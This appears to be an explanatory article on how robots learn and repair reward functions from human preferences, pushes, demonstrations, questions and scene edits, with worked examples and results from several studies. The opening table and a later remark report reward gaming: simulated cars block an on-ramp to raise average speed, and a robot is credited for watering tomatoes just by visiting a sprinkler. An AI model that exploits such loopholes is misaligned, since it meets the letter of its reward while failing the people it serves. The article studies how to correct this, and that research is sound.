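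| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so automated cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a driver model | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot visits a sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program, not a person, generated these comparisons from the true reward using the noisily rational model, because asking experts for so many would have cost too much. The 6,241 comparisons in the pandemic task pair each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of the other. At ten seconds per pair, a person would need about 17 hours per round. The smaller tasks would take an hour per round, which is more realistic.

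The researchers compared PBRR with learning a reward from scratch, with a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues that learns an additive correction using the ordinary loss, and with methods that keep the robot close to the reference policy. After two rounds of corrections, PBRR's policies earned substantially more true reward than every alternative on three tasks. On the fourth, merging traffic, PBRR tied with learning from scratch. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and outperformed the reference policy on each. These results are averages over only three training runs, but PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic.

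The tomato task shows why the alternatives struggled. The robot should water every tomato and earns the true reward only on its first visit to each. After 1,800 comparisons, the program that learned from scratch had learned that the simulated judge always preferred runs with more visits to tomatoes, so it rewarded every visit and the robot stayed at one tomato. The method by Cao and colleagues compared runs of the current policy with each other. Those runs all headed for the sprinkler, so the program learned to reward the tomatoes along the way and the robot never explored the rest of the grid.

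PBRR had similar trouble when the researchers removed its two added terms. The reference policy usually won the early comparisons, so the program raised the reward for that policy's behavior. The robot then copied that policy and left the same tomatoes dry.

The repaired rewards also worked when the researchers used them to train new policies from different random starting points. In the insulin task, though, training for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse, because it exposed an error in the reward that shorter training did not. A stronger algorithm can similarly expose a loophole in a reward that used to work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair, but this avoids the remaining error without correcting it.

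### How much the guarantees cover

One of PBRR's guarantees is that the total return it loses while learning grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a small number of states, returns that are a weighted sum of known features, and noisily rational judgements. It also requires PBRR to switch to other pairs of policies when those would be more informative. The experiments left this step out because nobody can compute it for tasks of that size.

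The other guarantee, for the version without extra exploration, is that once a round of correction leaves the robot's policy unchanged, that policy performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the judgements contain no errors and cover every pair of runs the two policies can produce, and that the corrected reward agrees with every judgement. It also assumes that people judge by how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. The experiments don't meet these conditions, because the simulated judge made random errors and judged by total reward.

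Matching the reference policy can also fall well short of the best policy. Suppose the person would most like the arm to take a third path, but the written reward scores that path too low. The reference policy takes a long way round the table. The robot first goes over the laptop, loses the comparison, and switches to the detour. The person prefers the detour to the long way round, and the written reward also scores it higher, so the program has nothing to correct and the robot never tries the third path.

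### What a preference is evidence of

A more basic objection applies to any method that learns from preferences: it may misread what people mean by them. RLHF systems for robots usually show people short clips, or *segments*, and assume that they choose by the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the clip departs from the best possible decisions. For a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to $s_n$, where actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

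$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available, and positive otherwise. Both accounts use the noisily rational formula, but one applies it to the sum of rewards and the other to negative regret.

The paper gives two pairs of clips for which the accounts differ. In the first pair, an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. In the second pair, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows the car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The numbers for the car are invented, with a penalty of 1 for a scrape and 50 for a crash.

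| Clip | Sum of rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | 4 |
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 50 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 |

If people judge by summed reward, they will be indifferent between the first two clips, and 73% of the time they will choose the car that is about to crash. If they judge by regret, they will choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time and almost always choose the escape. If someone chooses the escape and the program is designed to treat her choice as a comparison of sums, it will infer that scraping the wall yields more reward than driving along undamaged, and every similar choice will strengthen that inference.

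Summing rewards also loses information. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't change the difference between their sums, so rewards of −1 and +1 per step explain the same choices equally well. But if reaching the goal ends the run, an agent that earns +1 per step gets the most reward by never reaching it. In experiments by Knox and colleagues, this problem ruined learning until they added a workaround.

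Preferences based on sums and preferences based on regret also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better only if the win is worth more than 10. A person who compares sums without error prefers the win to the safe result, and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so her choices don't show which action is better. A person who judges by regret prefers either risky outcome, even the loss, to the safe result when the win is worth 11, and prefers the safe result when the win is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret always identify the best policies, while preferences based on sums sometimes don't.

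### What people actually chose

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts by asking people recruited online to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost small amounts for ordinary roads, brick roads and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as amounts of money and drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

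Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where a coin toss would score 0.69. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 0.57, and the summed-reward model about 0.54, so neither came close to fully explaining the choices. Some of the remaining loss comes from answers of "same", which no model of this kind can predict better than a coin toss. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position than it started from (a correlation of at least 0.3), so the sum alone can't explain their choices.

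The effect on the learned policies depended on the amount of data. With about 180 preferences or more, both the regret and summed-reward models led to nearly optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. These results understate the problem caused by the misreading, because the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that part, the model's policies performed worse than random driving.

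These participants knew the reward because the researchers had taught it to them. Someone correcting a robot at home has only her own idea of good behaviour, and may not know what the best action is. If she wrongly believes that the arm can't go around the laptop, she will judge its path against the wrong alternative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers, by Park and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which argue that people compare a clip with what the robot would usually do rather than with the best it could do.

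### Repairing a reward when the judgements are ambiguous

One way to reduce the problem is to compare whole runs. If two runs start in the same state and continue to the end, and actions have predictable results, the regret of each is the same fixed number minus its return, so both accounts favour the same run. This applies to the cup examples, and is one reason Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly simulated judgements of whole runs. The insulin task was an exception, because memory limits forced them to split each episode into thirds. But whole runs are harder for the program to use, since a single judgement about 300 steps of traffic doesn't show which step was at fault.

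*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge short clips by regret but the program assumes they judge by the sum of rewards. The regret of a single step is the best return available minus the return after taking that action. The negative of this difference is the *optimal advantage*, which the program learns instead of the reward.

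In the cup task with a true laptop penalty of 1, the direct path returns 6.2 and the detour 8.8. At the fork, turning towards the laptop therefore has an advantage of −2.6, and turning towards the detour has one of 0. A robot trained on exact advantages would still take the detour on this table, because the best actions score 0 and all others score less. But the advantages contain no penalty for being above a laptop, so a designer who reads them as a reward would misunderstand what the person wants. If the laptop moves, the −2.6 may still apply at the old fork.

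Directly fitting regret avoids this, but the program must compute the best possible return from every state and recompute it whenever the candidate reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximate these returns using a set of policies prepared in advance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it simplifies learning and a lot of earlier research builds on it. As its title suggests, another option is to change how people judge so that their choices fit the model. Knox and colleagues had already suggested that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design could influence which they use.

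## Correcting a learned reward through demonstrations, corrections and questions

A person who compares two runs judges them after the robot has finished, but someone standing beside the arm can correct it while it moves. If she sees the cup heading for the laptop, she can push the arm aside or guide it along a better path by hand. The robot then has to infer what she meant to correct.

### Learning from a push

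Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way but returns to its planned path once the person lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the weights in the reward are wrong.

A push lasts only a moment, so their program first estimates the whole path that the person seems to want. It takes the planned path $\xi_R$ and bends it smoothly around the point of the push to get a new path $\xi_H$. It then compares the feature totals $\Phi$ of the two paths and shifts the weights towards the features of the new one:

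$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how far one push moves the weights. The arm replans with the new weights during the run. To keep up in real time, the program stores only the best estimate of the weights, not a full posterior.

In the cup task, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 and the arm starts with a penalty of 0.1 per step and no laptop penalty. The person pushes the arm from the direct path towards the detour.

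| Feature | Direct path | Detour | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 12 | +4 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Steps above the laptop | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −0.06 |

With a reward of 10 for arrival, the direct path now returns 9.66 and the detour 9.76, so the arm takes the detour. But the push has mostly taught the arm that the person isn't in a hurry, which she didn't mean to convey. The detour gained 0.50 relative to the direct path, 0.32 from the smaller penalty on steps and only 0.18 from the laptop penalty.

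Because people push imprecisely, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce such unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. One remedy is to update only one weight per push, the weight of the feature that changed most. A 2018 study by Bajcsy and others found that this reduced the problem, according to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026). In the example, though, the number of steps changed by 4 and the number above the laptop by 3, so this rule would pick the wrong feature if it used the raw counts. The designer has to put the features on comparable scales first.

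In their user study, Bajcsy and colleagues compared the learning arm with one that gave way when pushed and then returned to its original path. Participants spent significantly less effort and less time pushing the learning arm in all three tasks. The researchers had given the arm the features it needed, so the study doesn't show what happens when a person cares about something the arm has no feature for.

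### When the robot has no feature for what matters

Suppose the arm's reward has a term for the number of steps but none for laptops. The first push towards the detour changes the step weight from −0.10 to −0.02. The direct path still returns slightly more reward (9.84 against 9.76), so the person has to push again, which raises the weight to +0.06. The arm now earns reward for every extra step, so it will take the detour, but it will also take unnecessary steps when the table is bare.

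Bobu and colleagues give a similar example: a person pushes a cup down towards the table, but the robot has no feature for height. A posterior over the weights can't reveal the missing feature, so they propose that the robot also estimate how well any of the available rewards explains what the person did.

Instead of fixing the reliability coefficient $\beta$ in advance, the robot infers it together with the weights:

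$$P(w, \beta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid w, \beta)\,P(w, \beta)$$

If some reward explains the person's input well, high values of $\beta$ become more probable. If her input looks like a mistake under every reward, low values become more probable, and the robot can take this as a sign that a feature is missing.

A small calculation shows how this works. Treat each push as a choice of the detour over the direct path, and let $\beta$ be either 0 (random pushes) or 5 (careful ones), with even odds at the start. The robot considers two candidate rewards, also with even odds. After two pushes, the results depend on which two they are:

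| Candidate rewards | Probability that she is careful | More probable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step of 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.03 | Neither (0.51 against 0.49) |
| Penalty per step of 0.1, with or without a laptop penalty of 1 | 0.67 | With the laptop penalty (0.83) |
| Penalty of 0.1 or bonus of 0.1 per step | 0.61 | Bonus per step (0.80) |

In the first row, neither candidate explains the pushes, so the robot's confidence drops sharply and its beliefs about the weights hardly change. After one push, a robot that fixed $\beta$ at 5 would be more than 99.9% sure that the penalty per step is 0.1 rather than 0.5, even though the push was not about steps.

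The last row shows a limitation that Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong reward can fit the pushes so well that the missing feature goes undetected. This will happen more often the more kinds of reward the robot can represent. Only more varied input will expose the error, for example when the arm strays from the direct path over a bare table and the person pushes it back. The researchers tested the method on a seven-joint arm, but only in motion-planning tasks with few features.

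In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng write that a robot that has detected a problem can ignore the person's input, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask for help. Ignoring the input keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it will still carry the cup over the laptop until the person teaches it the missing feature.

One way is a *feature trace*, in which the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a method from 2021, trains a neural network on a few such traces. As Ngui and colleagues describe it, the training encourages the feature's value to fall steadily along each trace, with similar starting values across traces and similar ending values. People then don't have to assign numbers to positions, which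 Bobu and Peng say they do imprecisely. They also point out that a robot may have the right feature but have learned it badly. In that case it needs more data on the old feature, not a new one, and telling whether a feature is missing or badly learned is still an open problem.

### Why a neglected feature looks unimportant

A demonstration can also mislead a robot that has all the right features. Someone guiding the arm by hand may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay no attention to the laptop, even though she cares about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu explain why the demonstrations alone can't reveal this. Their model gives each feature its own $\beta_i$ for how much attention the person paid to it:

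$$P(\tau \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $w_i$ affects the probability of a demonstration $\tau$. If the product for the laptop is zero, either the person doesn't mind the laptop or she wasn't thinking about it. More demonstrations of the same kind won't show which is true, so the robot has to ask her.

Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), first works out what to ask about. It relies on people keeping a feature fairly constant when they attend to it. Suppose that in five demonstrations the arm passes the laptop at 10, 35, 20, 50 and 15 centimetres, while the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2 degrees. The variances are 267.5 and 0.5, but they can't be compared directly because they have different units.

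ASQ therefore compares each variance with what it would be if people had attended to the feature and if they hadn't. The researchers estimated both cases by simulating demonstrators who cared about different combinations of features. The program then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected and picks the most probable one. Suppose the variance for the laptop is 8 times as probable under neglect as under attention, and the variance for tilt is 20 times as probable under attention. With equal prior odds, the four possible sets get these probabilities:

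| Neglected features | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.11 |
| Laptop distance | 8 | 0.85 |
| Cup tilt | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The robot now says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on this. If the person keeps well away from the laptop this time, her earlier carelessness was an oversight.

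The learning step uses the same weights $w$ for both batches of demonstrations but changes each feature's $\beta$ between them. In the first batch, $\beta$ is low for the laptop and high for the other features, and in the second the values are swapped. Without this adjustment, the earlier demonstrations would still count as evidence that the person doesn't mind the laptop, and any tilting in the new ones would count as evidence that she doesn't mind spills.

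### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

The simulated task had four features: the distances to a laptop, a person and the table, and the tilt of a coffee cup. A program gave the robot ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more on the features the robot asked about. With the extra demonstrations, ASQ learned a better reward than a robot that asked about random features, and one nearly as good as that of a robot that was told which features the program had neglected. The exception was the distance to the table, for which the first ten demonstrations already worked well because paths that were good on the other three features happened to stay low.

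The researchers then added four irrelevant objects, including an apple and a fork. ASQ used the language model GPT-5.2 to remove features that don't matter for the task, and did at least as well as random questions in every case. Part of this advantage comes from the language model, because the random questions could still be about the apple. The conditions also made detection easier, because the simulated demonstrators neglected features completely, just like those the researchers had used to estimate the two kinds of variance. Real people may only pay less attention to some features.

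Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them all four objectives in advance, so nobody could be indifferent to the laptop. Each person taught the arm under three conditions. In one, the arm gave no information about what it had learned. In another, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far. In the third, the experimenter read out a sentence naming the feature the arm was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance to people and the distance to the laptop.

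| What participants received | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Performance by the arm | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Name of the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The reward here is the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, divided by the range of true rewards across the test trajectories. Only demonstrations that followed an explanation improved this reward, by about 2% of that range (p < 0.001 against each alternative). Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

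Most of the gain seems to depend on the adjusted learning step. When the researchers learned from the same explained demonstrations without it, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When they applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The researchers argue that the adjustment is only justified after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but the study then supports combining explanation with the adjustment and doesn't show that explained demonstrations are better in themselves.

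The explanation did change what people tried to teach. Nearly all who received it said they had emphasised the feature it named. Those who had only watched the arm perform often misidentified the feature it had got wrong, even though they knew all four objectives. This is direct evidence that people can watch a robot make a mistake and still not know what to correct.

People can also misunderstand a request that names a feature. When the arm was uncertain about the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far from the laptop as they could. The standard deviation between participants was 0.137, more than double the 0.062 for the general request. ASQ treats high variance as a sign that nobody was paying attention, so it could misclassify this disagreement as neglect if a robot pooled demonstrations from several people.

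### Someone still has to list the features

ASQ assumes that the relevant features are already on the robot's list. If the list has no entry for laptops, the program never calculates how much the distance to them varies, so it never asks about them. The user study didn't test even the easier problem of picking the right feature from a complete list, because the explanation always named the correct one.

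The language model shortens the list. The researchers instructed it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop the feature when in doubt. This spares people pointless questions, but someone with an unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from one particular bowl, may never be asked about it.

Low variance can also be misleading. If the laptop always stands in the same corner, every demonstration may pass it at about the same distance by chance. ASQ would treat the low variance as a sign that the demonstrator was paying attention to the laptop. The robot would then have no reason to ask about it, and the arm could come too close when somebody moves the laptop.

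Bobu and colleagues' confidence estimate can show that a feature is missing from the robot's list but not which one, while ASQ can name a feature only if it is on the list. A robot could use both, asking about known features when their variance is high and asking for a feature trace when no known reward explains the person's input.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push changes several features at once, which is why the arm in the first example learned more about speed than about laptops. Ngui and colleagues let the person change the scene instead. The robot's motion stays fixed and plays back in extended reality, a virtual or partly virtual view of the workspace. The person moves objects in the scene until she finds the motion acceptable.

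In the cup task, she could drag the laptop out from under the path. The arm would still take 8 steps, but the number of steps above the laptop would fall from 3 to 0. If Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule were applied to this edit, the laptop weight would change from 0 to −0.06 and the step weight would stay at −0.10. After three such edits, the laptop weight would be −0.18, enough for the arm to prefer the detour, and the arm would still favor short paths on a bare table.

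FERRET, a method by Ngui and colleagues, doesn't use this rule. Like FERL, it learns a new feature from traces, but a trace can also be the movement of an object. One version, the relational model, describes the scene by the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, so moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left has the same effect on the input as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right. Another version, the graph model, treats objects as points in a network and can also represent relations between them, such as an open cup standing beside a laptop.

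The researchers tested both versions in three situations:

| Situation | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| The arm should avoid a laptop | All models learned this from moving the robot. From moving the laptop, only the relational model learned it about equally well |
| A harmless cup stands beside the laptop | From moving the robot, every model avoided the area around both objects. From moving the laptop, the relational model learned to avoid the laptop |
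| The arm should avoid the laptop only when it carries an open cup | FERL couldn't tell open from closed cups. Both new versions could, and the graph model did so more accurately |

The second situation is the best evidence for environment edits. If the cup and the laptop always stand together, no movement of the arm can show which one the person is concerned about, but moving one of the objects can. The improvement in the third result comes from telling the models whether the cup was open, not from editing the scene, because the researchers taught that preference by moving the robot.

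An edit can still be ambiguous. Dragging the laptop away from the path may also move it away from the cup beside it, and the person may have wanted either change. The designer also has to specify in advance what types of object exist and which properties they have, such as being open or fragile. The researchers made all the traces themselves. They plan a user study to see when people would rather correct the robot and when they would rather edit the scene. They also leave for future work how to learn how much a feature should matter relative to path length.

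### How the robot's behaviour changes the teaching

All these methods use people's actions, but a robot may also learn from a person's choice not to intervene. If the person lets a run go ahead without touching the arm, a program may count this as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such signals are.

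Sixty people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and corrected it by hand when they thought it was going wrong. The arm was heading for the right hole in 75% of its 64 runs for half of the participants, and in 25% for the rest. The researchers also varied how *legible* the motion was, meaning how early an observer could tell where the arm was going. Some arms took the shortest path, some exaggerated their movement towards the goal, and some first headed for a different hole. The arm followed a script, though participants believed it was learning from them.

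| | Competent arm | Incompetent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. People also stepped in earlier with the competent arm when its motion was legible or took the shortest path. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people corrected the arm, but the study had only ten people in each of its six groups and could easily have missed one.

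A program that counts silence as approval is probably at greater risk of error when the robot is bad at its task. Wang and colleagues advise treating silence as weaker approval when the robot is competent, but the rates in their table suggest the opposite. The incompetent arm was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 runs. If people miss 11.3% of these failures and correct 2.0% of the successes, they leave about 5 failures and 16 successes alone, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected runs are failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent arm. The paper reports these shares as 4.1% and 7.1%, which doesn't fit the rates in the table. Those rates do fit the total number of corrections, about 1,950.

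In this study, a competent arm was one that reached the right hole, and everyone knew which hole was right. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would correct a skilful arm that had learned the wrong reward.

People also change how they teach when they think the robot is learning. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) sorted 20 papers by how often the robot updates what it has learned: never, once after the session, at intervals, or continuously. Bajcsy and colleagues' arm would belong in the continuous group. In three of the papers, the robots didn't learn at all, so teaching could not improve them, but their scripted gaze and responses still led people to exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing.

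When a robot updates only once, after the session, the teacher can't see which demonstrations helped. Dallas and colleagues report that this leads to less varied demonstrations and worse learning. Their analysis, which they describe as preliminary, uses papers from one earlier publication's reference list, so it identifies patterns worth testing but doesn't show how common they are.

### Options the person never had

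A robot can also misread a correct demonstration because it is wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) defines the *choice set* as the options the person actually chose from. The noisily rational model compares the person's choice with every option in the set, so the inference goes wrong if the robot assumes the wrong set.

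Suppose the person minds the laptop at 1 per step but can't reach far enough to guide the arm around it, so she demonstrates the direct path. The robot assumes that she could also have shown the detour. With $\beta = 1$, it lowers the probability that she minds the laptop from 0.50 to 0.10, the same mistake as with the designer who overlooked the laptop during testing. If it accounted for her limited reach, it would leave the probability at 0.50.

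Freedman and colleagues measured the harm in small gridworlds with lava and a goal. A program gave the best demonstration in its own choice set, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers then compared the robot's true return with what it would have earned had it known the right set. They grouped the cases by how the sets differed and by whether the person could show the best demonstration at all:

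| Robot's assumption about the options | Could the person show the best one? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every group, so a wrong choice set often makes no difference to what the robot does. A negative loss means the error happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

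The last row is much worse because the person's demonstration can be the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants. In one case, the program demonstrated a long path through lava because its only alternative was slightly worse. The robot compared this path with shorter ones that touched less lava and inferred that long paths and lava were both good. The average of 2.06 comes from 24 cases and depends heavily on a few extreme ones (the largest loss was 24.7), so it is uncertain how large the harm typically is.

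A more realistic error also made the robot do worse. The simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The best demonstration avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected it, and lost 0.67 as a result. No people took part in any of these tests, and the researchers picked most of the choice sets at random.

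Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward assuming too many options when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in the arm example, the robot went wrong because it assumed an option that the person didn't have. It is safer to ask her whether she could have shown the detour.

### Was she teaching or just doing the task?

The robot can also be wrong about the purpose of a demonstration. Someone who doesn't mind the laptop might take the detour anyway, because the two paths are almost equally good to her. If she knows the robot is learning, she might pass over the laptop on purpose to show that this is fine. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call the first behaviour *literal* and the second *pedagogic*.

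The difference affects how much a robot should learn from a detour. If it assumes literal behaviour, one detour raises the probability that she minds the laptop from 0.50 to 0.70, as in the earlier single-choice example. If it assumes that a person who didn't mind would have passed over the laptop 95% of the time to show that, the probability rises to 0.95. That is too high if she was carrying a cup without trying to teach the robot anything.

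Milli and Dragan prove that the literal assumption is safer when the robot may have the wrong model. Let $U$ be how well the person and the robot do together, with the person's behaviour written first:

$$U(\text{ped}, \text{ped}) \ge U(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{ped})$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as one who doesn't. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a pair in which the robot mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as a pair in which it mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

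They checked this on demonstrations from 60 people in a gridworld whose coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. The results partly matched the theory. The literal robot with people who were teaching inferred the correct reward significantly more often than the pedagogic robot with people who weren't. When both robots learned from people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better, though not significantly. This is probably because people differ in how much they teach, which harms the pedagogic robot more. Estimating how pedagogic each person was didn't help, and a model that predicted people's actions more accurately sometimes led to worse inferences about the reward.

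ASQ makes a strong assumption of this kind when it gives the named feature a high $\beta$ and the others a low one. The assumption is better justified here because the robot has just asked the person to focus on that feature. But participants following the same request still disagreed about what to show near the laptop.

### Telling the teacher what the robot has learned

A person can correct these misreadings only if she finds out about them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) surveys ways that robots can use sight, sound or touch to show people what they have learned. One system it cites, by Mullen and others, uses augmented reality and touch to show the goals a robot has inferred. Touch could especially suit physical corrections, since the person already has her hands on the arm.

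Bobu and Peng observe that researchers have studied how robots can communicate what they have learned less than how people can communicate with robots. They suggest that a robot show simulated demonstrations or describe its intended behaviour in words before anyone uses it. The Franka study gives some reason to do both. People who saw only the arm's behaviour often picked the wrong feature, while people who heard only the feature's name disagreed about what to do with it. The study proposes showing the intended behaviour along with the name.

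Behaviour can also look right when the reward is wrong. After one push in the first example, the arm takes the detour, so the person has no reason to push again. She will probably think it has learned about the laptop. If the arm showed her that it had cut its penalty for extra steps from 0.10 to 0.02, she could correct this before it started taking unnecessary steps.
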